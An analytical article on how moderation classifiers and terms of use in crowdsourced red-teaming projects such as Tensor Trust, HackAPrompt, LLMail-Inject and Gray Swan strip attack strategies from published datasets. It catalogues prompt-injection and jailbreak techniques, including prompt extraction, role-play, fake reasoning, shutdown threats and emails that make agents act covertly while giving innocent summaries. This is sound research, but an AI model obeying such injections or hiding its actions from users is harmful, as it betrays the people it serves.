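# Moderation classifiers in crowdsourced AI red-teaming, and the attack strategies they remove from the data

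## Crowdsourced red-teaming, moderation scores and terms of use

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. In crowdsourced red-teaming, many people, either members of the public or paid workers, do this through a game, a competition or an open website. The organisers keep what people typed and often publish it so that other researchers can study the attacks and try them on newer models. Many of these projects also set rules on language and content, and enforce them with a moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories such as hate, harassment, sexual content and violence. Moderation keeps the projects lawful and bearable to run, but it can also remove attacks that use profanity, hateful language or other forbidden content.

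Researchers crowdsource red-teaming partly to get attacks written by people. Software can also search for text that breaks a model, but the strings it finds are often hard to interpret. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Trust*, preferred human attacks for that reason, and because people draw on outside knowledge. For example, players of their online game took a rare word from a forum post's list of words that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat, and found that it strengthened their attacks on that model. Players also copied each other, so good tricks spread and changed, a process that a small group of researchers would struggle to reproduce.

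Prompt injection is input that makes a model override the instructions its application gave it. For example, a recipe website might tell its chatbot to answer only questions about cooking, and a visitor might type that the cooking rule ended yesterday and ask for a limerick about trains. The injection works if the chatbot writes the limerick. A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A harmless example would be getting a model trained never to swear to say "damn" by having it play a pirate. The target is whatever the organisers ask participants to make the model do. In Tensor Trust, it was to print the harmless phrase "access granted".

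An attack's strategy is its general method, such as role-play or a false claim of authority, rather than its exact wording. The visitor to the recipe site could say politely that the cooking rule has ended, or say it with a string of insults, and the strategy would be the same. A moderation classifier scores the wording, so it can flag an insulting attack even when the target is harmless. It can also flag a polite attack because the target is harmful.

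### How a moderation classifier scores text

Work in this field often uses OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free web service that classifies text and images. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. In a sample result from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The overall flag is on because a single flagged category is enough to set it, as *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) explains. A project that looks only at the overall flag therefore cannot tell a racial slur from a description of a fist fight.

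The current model has thirteen categories, in six families:

| Family | What the main category covers | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Threatening |
| Hate | Hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste | Threatening |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | Violent |
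| Self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm | Intent; instructions |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services | Minors |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Graphic |

Profanity is not on the list, though a curse aimed at the model may well score as harassment. Perspective API, a rival service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores profanity separately. The illicit categories are especially relevant to jailbreaks. OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example, and a contest that asks people to extract forbidden instructions will collect many similar phrases.

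None of these categories depends on why somebody wrote the text. OpenAI notes that even a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. It tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

In late 2026 the name "omni-moderation-latest" still points to a version dated 26 September 2024, the only one listed on OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page. The only new moderation model in OpenAI's *Changelog* for the second half of 2026 is a separate image classifier for child sexual abuse material, open only to approved organisations. OpenAI built the 2024 version on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), this version added the illicit categories and calibrated the scores, so that a score should now match the probability that the text breaks the policy.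 If that held exactly, about seven in ten texts with a score of 0.7 would be violations. It may not hold for attacks, which people write specifically to confuse models. OpenAI withdrew the earlier text-only models in October 2025, so nobody can now recompute the scores in a 2023 dataset with the same classifier.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best account of how such a model learns its categories, though it describes the first generation of OpenAI's system. The main difficulty was that undesired content was rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. The team drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information, and scored the texts with its latest model. It then chose some texts for labelling at random, some because their score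 was high, and some because their score was close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the texts chosen by this mixed method received at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of texts chosen purely at random.

People then labelled the texts under detailed written instructions, which the team revised in regular meetings about borderline cases and disagreements. Auditors checked samples of the labels. The team also looked for mistakes by splitting the training data in two, training a separate model on each half, and having each model score the half it had not seen. Texts whose scores contradicted their human labels became candidates for relabelling. For categories with too few real examples, the team used GPT-3 to write artificial ones. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes much the same process for the current model.

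Some of the weaknesses that Markov and colleagues reported in their model are relevant to red-teaming data. The model handled typos and disguised spellings badly. It gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign and to harmless phrases such as "black cats". Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English. These findings apply to the 2022 model, and OpenAI has since reported large gains in other languages. But they suggest how a filter could skew a collection of attacks, for example by removing an insult in plain English but keeping the same insult when it has spaces between the letters.

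The scores can also change when the same text is submitted again. Weber and colleagues ran 1,592 German newspaper comments through several classifiers three times each, using the June 2024 versions. OpenAI described its moderation service as nearly deterministic, but the outputs varied slightly between runs. This does not matter for most texts, but a text close to the cut-off may be flagged in one run and pass in another, which is a reason to store the score and model version as well as the flag.

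### Threshold, precision and recall

The threshold is the cut-off above which a score becomes a flag. Developers can use OpenAI's flags or apply their own threshold to the scores. Precision is the share of flagged texts that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking texts that get flagged.

Suppose a game collects 1,000 attacks, of which 50 break its rules. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 80 texts, and 40 of those are real violations. Precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If the organisers raise the threshold to 0.8, the classifier flags only 30 texts, 27 of them real violations, so precision rises to 90% and recall falls to 54%. Deleting every flagged text would remove 40 legitimate attacks and leave 10 violations in the data at the lower threshold, compared with 3 legitimate attacks removed and 23 violations left at the higher one.

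Plain accuracy would hide this, since a classifier that flagged nothing would still classify 950 of the 1,000 correctly. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers. The area under the precision-recall curve is a better summary, because it covers every possible threshold. It equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For the current model, OpenAI reports values from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These values come from public test data, so error rates on real chatbot conversations need measuring separately.

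The right threshold depends on what happens to text after it is flagged. The newspaper moderators Weber and colleagues had in mind wanted high recall and could tolerate false alarms, because a person checks every comment anyway. If flagged text is deleted without review, false alarms remove useful data. One project may need two thresholds for the same score. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), an experiment in which chatbots talked with Reddit users about their toxic comments, required a Perspective score of 0.7 for comments that human moderators had dealt with and 0.85 for comments that software had removed.

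### Why projects enforce terms of use on attackers

A research group that invites people to attack a model may still restrict their language, partly because it often rents the model from a company and has to follow that company's rules. Tensor Trust's terms of use, which players accepted by creating an account, prohibited submitting anything hateful, toxic, graphic or lewd, or anything else that violated OpenAI's terms. A group that ignored its provider's terms would risk losing access to the model and being unable to continue the project.

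Other people also have to read the attacks. Toyer and colleagues showed each player the full history of attacks on their account, so a player could read a slur that a stranger had typed at the model. Staff who review flagged text read many of the worst attacks.

Since February 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms, including smaller ones, to act against illegal content such as hate speech. Whether it applies to a particular research website depends on how the site works and where it operates. The law is much clearer on child sexual abuse material. Developers are not allowed to screen for it with the moderation filter, because OpenAI tells them never to submit known material of this kind and not to send suspected material to the general moderation model.

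Toyer and colleagues told players in advance that they planned to release all submissions, with timestamps and random identifiers linking each player's texts, and asked them to keep personal information and real passwords out of the game. A public dataset is practically impossible to recall once people have downloaded it. Organisers who would tolerate offensive text on their own server may reasonably be reluctant to publish it under their university's name.

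### Where a filter can act

The earliest point to filter submissions is before the model sees them. The program scores each one and rejects any that exceed the threshold. This protects the provider's service best but loses the most information for researchers, because the model never answers and nobody learns whether the attack would have worked.

A filter can also act on the model's answer. OpenAI advises developers to review the moderation results before they show an answer to a user. A project could hold back any answer that the classifier flags and have the model try again until an answer passes. This would probably change little in a study where people get help with writing blog posts, but it would ruin a jailbreak contest, because a successful attack produces forbidden content. The participant would see a harmless replacement and conclude that the attack had failed, and the success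 would go unrecorded unless the organisers had logged the first answer.

OpenAI's service now lets a developer request moderation scores for both the user's text and the model's answer in the same call that generates the answer. The model still generates normally, and the developer decides how to use the scores. If the moderation step fails, the response contains an error in place of the scores, so a project also has to decide whether to treat unscored text as clean.

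Organisers can instead let everything through and review flagged text later, as Toyer and colleagues did with some of theirs. The reviewer can then see both the attack and the answer, and can overrule the classifier. This takes staff time and exposes other participants to some of the text in the meantime. Filtering at publication harms the research even less, because the team can keep the full data and cut text only from the copy it releases. It can then count what it cut, or offer the uncut version through gated release to people who apply and accept conditions.

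Finally, a project can act against an account. OpenAI's guide lists this as an ordinary use of moderation results, and Toyer and colleagues banned a few players for repeated and egregious violations.

These measures have three separate selection effects on the data, meaning that a project's rule for what it keeps makes the collected data differ from what people did or would have done. Removed text is the easiest to deal with, because organisers who save it, or at least record its category and attack strategy, can report how much was removed and what kind.

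Bans are harder to account for because they remove everything the person would have written afterwards, much of which might have been inoffensive. Ten bans could have almost no effect on a dataset, or they could remove a whole line of attack if the banned players were unusually inventive.

If players avoid writing something because they know the rules prohibit it, the log has no record of it. Suppose two players both think of wrapping an attack in an obscene story. One submits it and gets flagged, while the other remembers the terms of use and tries something else. The log shows only one of the two lost attacks. A low count of flags is therefore ambiguous, because the players may have had no use for such language, or they may have held back when they would otherwise have used it.

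## Tensor Trust: flagging by score, reviewing by hand, banning accounts

The target in Tensor Trust was harmless, so any slur or obscenity in an attack was the player's own choice. Toyer and colleagues believed they had lost little to moderation. They may well be right, but they published no figures that readers could use to check.

### How the game works

Each player in the game has a bank account of play money and protects it with a defence made up of an opening prompt, a secret access code and a closing prompt. The prompts tell a language model to answer "access granted" when somebody enters the code and to refuse otherwise. When a player saves a defence, the game puts the access code between the two prompts, sends the whole text to the model, and accepts the defence only if the model grants access. This prevents players from winning with a defence that rejects everyone.

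An attacker picks another player's account and types up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words), which the game inserts where the access code would go. The attacker cannot see the prompts or the code, but does see the model's answer. If the answer is "access granted", the attacker steals part of the defender's balance. If not, the defender earns a small amount. The check ignores capitalization and any punctuation around the phrase, but an extra word makes the attack fail.

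Players found two ways to gain access. Prompt hijacking overrides the defence, so the model grants access without the code. Prompt extraction makes the model reveal enough of the defence for the attacker to work out the code and enter it. Extraction was often possible because many defenders wrote the code into their prompts. One defender, for example, had told the model that the password was "french toast". When an attacker asked the model to repeat its prompt in detail as a list, the password was the first item.

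The team published the data twice, first with the 2023 paper and then in a larger release with the version for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference:

| | First release | ICLR 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 126,808 | 563,349 |
| Distinct attack texts | 69,906 | 294,680 |
| Defences | 46,457 | 118,377 |
| Distinct defences | 39,731 | 95,706 |
| Models that players attacked | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2, PaLM Chat Bison |

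Toyer and colleagues point out that all the analysis in the later version still uses only the first 127,000 attacks and 46,000 defences. Each attack record contains the text, the timestamp, the player identifiers, the model's answer, the result, and both players' balances before and after the attack, so researchers can follow one player's attempts in order.

### Moderation while the game ran

Every page of the website gave players easy access to the terms of use they had accepted. Besides offensive content, the terms prohibited bots and anything else that would spoil the game for others. The team also stored IP addresses and browser versions, partly to prevent abuse, and kept them out of the public data.

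The team used the overall score from OpenAI's moderation endpoint to flag texts that might break the terms. They scored all four texts a player could write: the opening prompt, the access code, the closing prompt and the attack. They had to check defences as well as attacks because a successful extraction shows the defender's text to another player.

It is unclear what the overall score was. OpenAI's current guide lists no such score, though the 2023 service may have had one. The team may have meant the overall flag, in which case OpenAI had set the thresholds, or it may have calculated its own score, such as the highest category score. Either way, fictional violence could have triggered it, and some fictional violence was bound to come up in a game about security systems. In one example attack the team printed, the model plays the guard of a secret laboratory and must say "access granted"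 or everyone will die. A classifier trained to detect depictions of death might well flag that attack, although the attack breaks no sensible rule.

A team member then read some of the flagged messages to decide whether they broke the terms. Toyer and colleagues don't mention blocking flagged attacks from reaching the model, so these attacks presumably ran as usual and appeared in the defender's attack history.

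The team banned accounts only "in a few isolated cases", giving the example of a player who clearly intended to spread racial slurs. Bans seem to have been a last resort for people abusing the game, and the team reports none for a single bad word.

### Cleaning before release

While preparing the data for publication, the team moderated the text again, this time with word lists. Some players had cursed at the model in their attacks, which the team attributed to frustration with strong defences. Cursing was uncommon, but the team tried to remove the most extreme examples. It searched for terms on a banned list, read the matches to find other inappropriate language, and searched again for the new terms. Finally, it checked for common names and words used in hate speech, and removed those too.

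The team targeted only the most extreme cursing, so the released data should still contain milder language. For example, one printed attack tells the model to begin its reply with "bozo bozo bozo".

A word search makes different mistakes from a classifier. It ignores context, so it would flag a defence that tells the model to reject a slur as well as an attack that uses it. It also misses encoded text, such as the attacks some players wrote in binary code. Reading the matches helped the team find words that occur alongside the listed ones, but an offensive attack with none of those words would have stayed in the data.

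The description of the last step doesn't make clear whether "removed these" refers to the words or to the whole records that contained them. Deleting whole records would have removed the attack strategies too, whereas cutting only the words would have left the rest of each attack to study. The check for names could have affected role-play attacks more than others, because they often involve characters. At least some named characters do appear in the paper, such as Agent Grant, the hero of the laboratory story.

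### The missing figures

Toyer and colleagues describe the public data as a full dump minus a small number of samples that broke the terms. But a small share of a large dataset can still be a lot of text. One in a thousand of the 563,349 attacks would be 563, while the rarest strategies in the team's own analysis have 22 examples each. The paper gives no figure for the share and omits several other details that a reader would need to judge the loss:

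- the threshold for a flag, or whether the team simply used OpenAI's own
- how many texts the classifier flagged, in which categories, and how many of them were attacks rather than defences
- what share of the flagged texts a person reviewed, how the team chose them, and how many turned out to be real violations
- what happened to flagged texts that nobody reviewed
- how many accounts the team banned, and whether their earlier attacks stayed in the data
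- how many records the final cleaning changed or removed, and whether it covered defences and model answers as well as attacks

The unreviewed texts may matter most. The classifier's false alarms did no harm if the team kept every unreviewed text that the word search didn't catch, but each one removed an attack from the data if the team left all the unreviewed texts out. Some of those false alarms could have involved polite text, because Markov and colleagues had found that OpenAI's 2022 model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, and Tensor Trust players often filled their attacks with rows of symbols.

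The ICLR version repeats the 2023 description of moderation and cleaning word for word, although the number of attacks had more than quadrupled and the game had added models from two more companies. The printed terms still list OpenAI as the only service provider. Readers therefore cannot tell whether "a few isolated cases" refers to the first release or the whole dataset.

### Was the loss small?

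Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the terms may have kept them from capturing attack strategies that use forbidden language, but they do not believe this severely limited the quality of the attacks. They make both remarks about live moderation and give no similar caution about the cleaning before release, although it could remove the same kind of attack.

The best reason to believe them is that a successful hijack produced only two harmless words. Players had no reason to provoke a shocking answer, since it would have failed the check.

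The team's reading of the cursing also supports its view, since a player who insults the model after losing several times to a strong defence is probably venting frustration. Deleting that message loses very little information about the weaknesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though it loses some about the player's mood.

Many strategies also came from outside the game, like the rare token from the forum post. Someone had already shown on Twitter that long runs of repeated characters could make GPT-3.5 Turbo behave unexpectedly. One player told the team that GPT-4 had written a popular opening line about confusion in the earlier message. Banning one player would not have kept ideas like these out of the game for long, because another player could have brought them in.

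But the team inferred frustration from what people typed, and the same words could have been an attempt to pressure the model. Players did try pressure. In one printed attack, a player warns the model that it will be shut down for breaking OpenAI's policies unless it always answers "access granted". Abuse might work in a similar way, or it might make the model more likely to refuse. HackAPrompt, a competition with a similar set-up, and collections of forum jailbreaks offer better evidence on this question. Toyer and colleagues could have tested it by comparing how often flagged and unflagged attacks succeeded against the same defences, but they report no such comparison.

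"Attack quality" is also a vague measure. The average attack could be just as strong after moderation even if one kind of attack had disappeared. That loss would matter to someone who wanted to know every way a model can fail, though not much to someone who wanted a large supply of working attacks.

The target is also less reassuring when people use the attacks outside the game, as the team did. It took three attacks from the game, replaced the request for "access granted" with ten phrasings of a request for a joke about Kim Jong Un, and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which normally refused to tell one. One attack worked reliably on all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than pasting part of a bicycle review in front of the request. The team also got bomb-making instructions out of two applications, though this took extra manual work. A developer using the dataset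 to prepare a model for this kind of misuse would have more reason to care about abusive attacks missing from the data than the organisers of a password game did.

Rules can also change what players think of trying. At one stage, the game barred players in the top rank from attacking accounts in the lowest, and the team found that this discouraged its best players from inventing interesting attacks. To get more varied attacks, it replaced the ban with restrictions on the text. Players attacking a lower-ranked account might have to write without vowels, for example, or use only standard English words and punctuation. A rule against offensive language may have led some players to drop a promising idea and others to find a new one because the obvious wording was off limits.

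### Broken sequences and attacks that never spread

The game's design suggests that a removal or a ban could also affect records that contain nothing offensive, though Toyer and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

Extraction takes at least two steps, because the attacker must first get the access code or a hint from the model and then enter the code. Tensor Trust used this to find extraction attacks in the data, counting an attack as a suspected extraction if the model printed the exact code or the attacker entered the correct code immediately afterwards. The second test catches attacks that only produced a hint. In one case, the model told the attacker to name the loser of the 2018 World Cup final, and the code was "Croatia".

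Suppose a defender chooses an obscene phrase as the access code. An attacker politely gets a hint out of the model in one record, then guesses the phrase and types it in the next. A word search before release deletes the second record because it contains the obscenity. The first record then looks like a failed attack, even though it worked and contains no bad language. A ban between two steps would also cut the sequence short.

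Researchers might be able to detect deleted records from players' balances. A successful attack moves money from the defender to the attacker, and a failed one pays the defender. If a player's balance changes between consecutive records without explanation, an attack is probably missing. Researchers could use these changes to estimate how many records the team deleted, but they could not recover the text. The method would not detect single words cut from records that were kept, and any other source of money in the game would distort the estimate.

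A small intervention could also have a larger effect because players copy each other. The team saw successful attacks spread in waves over nine weeks. Most players began by asking the model directly, then took up a story in which the model plays a sentient door, and later switched to the rare token. Each wave probably started with a few people. If one of them had written the first version in abusive language and the team had banned the account that day, far fewer players would have seen the attack.

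The idea could still have survived. Unless the team also deleted the attack from the account's history, the first defender would already have seen it and could have copied the method without the abuse. This seems fairly likely for a strategy that worked well, since a player who wants to win has no reason to keep an insult that adds nothing. But if the attack worked because of the abuse, nobody could have copied it without breaking the terms.

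Early bans could also have affected the team's benchmarks, two smaller sets of tested attack-and-defence pairs (775 for hijacking and 569 for extraction) that other researchers can use to compare models. When choosing candidates for the hijacking set, the team discarded every attack that players had used against only one account, assuming it would not work elsewhere. If the team banned a player after a single successful hijack and nobody copied the attack, this filter would remove it from the candidates even if its text stayed in the release.

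A filter unrelated to moderation may also have reduced the amount of abusive text in the benchmarks. The team kept a pair only if the attack succeeded against at least two of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2. Claude Instant often refused to follow defences that mentioned security or violence. If two of the models similarly refused to respond to an abusive attack, this filter would have removed it.

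### Why the strategy table has no row for abuse

Toyer and colleagues identified the players' strategies with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of tokens that tend to occur together. The researcher does not define the topics beforehand.

The team ran the method on 3,912 different successful attacks, of which 2,326 were suspected extractions and 1,586 suspected hijacks. It assigned an attack to a topic if the probability reached 0.5, and considered only topics with more than ten attacks. This left 41 topics. The team looked at the most typical words and ten random examples from each, dropped the topics that made no sense, and merged similar ones. Sixteen strategies remained:

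| Strategy | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Ask directly for the prompt or for "access granted" | 374 |
| Begin with the same characters many times over | 304 |
| Tell the model how to begin its answer | 221 |
| Claim that the earlier text was ambiguous or wrong | 193 |
| Change, add or cancel instructions | 161 |
| Ask for code, pseudocode or a manual | 126 |
| Make the model play a sentient door | 109 |
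| Include the rare token | 83 |
| Ask for a poem, rap or story containing the password | 52 |
| Write a placeholder such as "correct access code" | 51 |
| Ask the model to run code that prints the phrase | 35 |
| Ask the model to confirm that it understands | 31 |
| Leave out the spaces | 29 |
| Give examples of the model granting access | 26 |
| Other role-play | 22 |
| Write in binary | 22 |

There is no row for insults, obscenity or hate, but such language may still have worked. The method can only group texts in its input, so if moderation removed every attack of a certain style beforehand, that style could not form a topic, however successful the attacks had been.

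Removing only some of these attacks could keep a style out of the published table, as if nobody had tried it. Suppose that 14 successful attacks share an abusive style and would have formed their own topic. If the team deletes four, the remaining ten miss the cut-off of more than ten.

Even abusive attacks that stayed in the data might not appear in the table's strategy counts. The counts add up to 1,839, so at least 2,073 of the 3,912 attacks belong to none of the sixteen strategies. Players also combined strategies, so an attack that opened with rows of symbols and then swore at the model might be counted as repeated characters. The team calls the counts very rough estimates.

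It is also unclear whether the team ran this analysis before or after cleaning the data. If the analysis came first, the word search cannot explain why abuse has no row. The remaining explanations would be the bans, the players' restraint, the limits of the method, or that abusive attacks rarely succeeded.

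## HackAPrompt, LLMail-Inject and forum jailbreaks: when offensive language is part of the attack

Offensive language can appear in an attack for at least three reasons. It may be what the attacker wants the model to produce, as when someone asks for a racist joke. It may be part of the method, as when an attacker tells the model to play a foul-mouthed character, hoping the character won't refuse. Or the attacker may just be venting, which is how Toyer and colleagues explained the cursing in Tensor Trust.

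A moderation classifier cannot tell whether offensive language is venting, part of the attack method, or the output the attacker asked for, but the effects of deleting it differ greatly. Deleting venting is no great loss. If the language is part of the method, deletion removes an attack strategy. If it is what the attacker asked for, deletion also removes whatever strategy the attacker used to get it, even an entirely inoffensive one.

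How often each case occurs depends largely on what attackers are trying to make the model do. In a contest to make a model print a fixed phrase, offensive language can only be part of the method or a way of venting. In a study of harmful answers, the offensive text may be the result the researchers are looking for.

### HackAPrompt: a harmless phrase and uncleaned data

HackAPrompt was an online competition that ran in May and June 2023. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, report that more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries competed for $37,500 in prizes. Each of the ten challenges used a prompt that gave the model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish. Competitors typed text into a gap in the prompt and tried to make the model print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a secret key. They could choose among GPT-3, GPT-3.5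 Turbo and FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google.

The organisers chose this target partly because a program could check it and partly to avoid generating anything truly harmful. The only content rule they describe discouraged using or creating illegal materials. They published the data exactly as collected. In their datasheet, a standard form documenting how a dataset was made, they acknowledge that the data contains inappropriate language and that nobody checked all of it by hand. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that the dataset contains no harmful content that could cause damage. Both statements can be true if "harmful" means dangerous instructions rather than insults, but without a full inspection, the claim that there is no harmful content is an expectation based on the target.

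HackAPrompt is a useful comparison for Tensor Trust, where abuse might be missing from the list of strategies because the team had removed it. Schulhoff and colleagues removed nothing, and none of the 29 techniques they document depends on insults, profanity or hate. This gives only limited support to Toyer and colleagues' belief that they had lost little, because Schulhoff and colleagues built their list from earlier papers and added new attacks they noticed. They then had GPT-4 sort 1,000 of the prompts into the listed types, so a technique that wasn't on the list could not appear in the counts.

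The scoring also gave competitors a reason to leave insults out. Each token lowered a prompt's score in proportion to the difficulty of the challenge, and successes against GPT-3.5 Turbo counted double. Five extra tokens of swearing in an attack on that model, at difficulty 3, would have lowered the score by 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 points. This is tiny compared with a score in the tens of thousands, but competitors shortened their prompts heavily as the deadline approached, and an insult that didn't help the attack would have been among the first things they cut.

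Any venting is therefore more likely to be in the first of the two datasets that the team released:

| | Playground | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | Prompts people tried out on the website | Prompts people entered for the leaderboard |
| Prompts analysed | 560,161 | 41,596 |
| Share that succeeded | 7.7% | 83.2% |
| Can prompts be linked to a person? | No | Only within one submitted file |

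Venting is hard to identify in HackAPrompt's playground data because the entries are anonymous and not linked to each other. A curse that follows twenty failed attempts probably expresses frustration, while one that appears in the first attempt and every later one looks more like part of the attack. Tensor Trust's data include player identifiers, which make this comparison possible.

A researcher who ran a moderation classifier over HackAPrompt would also have to choose carefully between scoring the competitor's text and scoring the full prompt, which includes the organisers' words. The data stores the two separately. One of the harder challenges has a long prompt that describes jailbreak personas with no morals who produce violent or sexual content. If the classifier scored the full prompt, it might flag every attempt at that challenge, including the polite ones, because of the organisers'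 text.

### LLMail-Inject: a ban on offensive entries

LLMail-Inject was a contest in indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, rather than talking to the model directly. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that summarises a user's mail or answers questions about it. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message to a fixed address. In most levels the message only had to contain the word "confirmation", but in the hardest level it had to include a profit forecast from another email.

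The attack had to get through several stages. In some levels, the assistant first had to retrieve the email from a database of messages. The email then had to get past one or more defences, such as a classifier trained to spot injections or a second language model acting as a judge. Finally, the assistant had to call its email tool with the right address and text. Fewer than 1% of the first phase's 370,724 submissions passed every stage. A second phase with stronger defences added 90,916 submissions. After removing repeats, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted 208,095 different prompts from 839 participants.

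LLMail-Inject's rules on content were much stricter than HackAPrompt's. An entry was ineligible if it contained anything that Microsoft, the organiser, judged to be obscene, offensive, violent, defamatory, disparaging or illegal. It also couldn't promote alcohol, drugs, tobacco or a political agenda, or reflect badly on Microsoft. The organisers do not seem to have applied these rules literally, since the successful attack on the first page of their paper is a chatty email that promises a colleague "pizza and beer" as thanks for sending the confirmation.

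Abdelnabi and colleagues report that they saw no offensive content, but say they cannot absolutely guarantee there is none. They don't describe searching for it. They read 200 prompts by hand to check whether a language model had correctly labelled them as attacks. Even if those 200 were a random sample and the reviewers would have noticed anything offensive, finding none would be consistent with a rate of up to about 1.5%, or roughly 3,000 of the 208,095 prompts.

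The ban still probably kept very little out of the dataset, because offensive language made an attack less likely to succeed. An attack email works best if it passes for normal business mail, as many of the successful ones did, and abuse would make a judge more likely to suspect it. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the successful attacks of the second phase into 12 families, which include false authority, forged summaries, imitation of the tool's own format and social pressure. Social pressure is the closest of these to abuse, and in the pizza email it takes the form of a colleague whose boss is yelling at him.

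Anyone can check the claim about offensive content, because Microsoft released every submission, successful or not, under a licence that allows free reuse. The records include timestamps and team identifiers, and most of the distinct prompts have labels for the type of attack. None of the labels covers offensive language, so a researcher would have to add moderation scores to check the claim.

### The Gray Swan competition: a harmful action behind a polite answer

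In a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, attackers had to make a model do something harmful while its visible answer looked innocent. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, including four from a pilot round that they excluded from the main results. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one scenario, a spoofed marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read, then give the user a normal summary that mentioned neither the urgent message nor the injected instruction.

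After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, each a single attack attempt. The 464 participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model also scored how well the answer concealed it. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of chats, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5%.

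Dziemian and colleagues mention no limits on participants' language when they describe the design. They asked vendors that normally put classifiers or other guardrails in front of their models to switch those guardrails off, which made sense because the aim was to test the models themselves.

Gray Swan released little of the resulting data to the public, for reasons unrelated to offensive language. It published 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All of them had worked against Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and none worked on any closed model in later tests. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and only government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute received everything. Outside researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model on a larger set of 2,679 attacks, but they don't get to see the attacks.

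This restriction favors weaker attacks. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while none of the Qwen attacks in the larger set worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Studying only the public sample would therefore teach someone mostly about attacks that strong models already resist. A moderation filter would have to be very aggressive to distort the public data as much.

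The competition's results also suggest that banning one participant could remove a whole attack strategy from the data. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 attacks, all from one participant, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also came from one person each. If the organisers had banned the author of the simulation attacks for bad language in the first days, they might have lost the most widely effective template in the competition.

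### Politeness, threats and emotional appeals

If rudeness makes models easier to attack, even a contest with a harmless target loses useful data when it deletes rude attacks. HackAPrompt and the Gray Swan competition both offer some evidence on tone, but neither directly tested its effect.

Schulhoff and colleagues found that "please" was one of the 50 most common words in HackAPrompt but was significantly rarer in successful prompts. They took this as a sign that treating the model like a person doesn't necessarily help. The finding isn't evidence that rudeness helps, since prompts without "please" are usually neutral. Beginners may also have written "please" more often and failed for other reasons, and the length penalty encouraged skilled competitors to cut unnecessary words, including "please".

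Dziemian and colleagues had language models label each attempt with the strategies it used, about four on average, from a list of 27. No strategy on the list consists of insults or profanity. The most relevant ones had these success rates:

| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning written as if it were the model's own (the most successful strategy) | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Promise of reward or threat of punishment | 6,575 | 4.0% |
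| Claim of urgency or emergency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Emotional appeal or rapport | 1,152 | 1.6% |

The rate for all attempts was 3.2%, so rewards and threats did slightly better than average and emotional appeals did worse. The threats are not necessarily offensive. The printed example warns of lost tokens and termination in the style of an official protocol, and a moderation classifier might well pass it. The category also includes promises, so the 4.0% cannot be attributed to threats alone. The figure for emotional appeals is based on only about 18 successes, and the example is a friendly message with a joke and an offer of drinks.

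Most attempts also combined several strategies, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. An attack containing a threat may have succeeded mainly because of a forged system message that came with it. To separate the two effects, someone would have to write the same attack in neutral, rude and threatening versions and run each many times against the same model. Repeated runs are necessary because some of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's data failed when the team reran them on the same model.

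Such an experiment would need to use real attacks. Rudeness might slightly change how well a model answers exam questions, but that would not show whether rudeness makes the model ignore its instructions or give an answer it was trained to refuse.

### Forum jailbreaks: a community built around profanity

Offensive language is much harder to separate from the attack when the attacker wants a harmful answer. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic asked human annotators to attack language models directly to draw out harmful behaviour. Schulhoff and colleagues contrast this with HackAPrompt, where the model had a task such as translation and the attacker had to make it do something else. In a study like Anthropic's, an offensive answer can count as a success, so removing offensive text removes results. The attacks may also score highly on a moderation classifier, since somebody who wants a hateful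 speech has to tell the model who it should be about.

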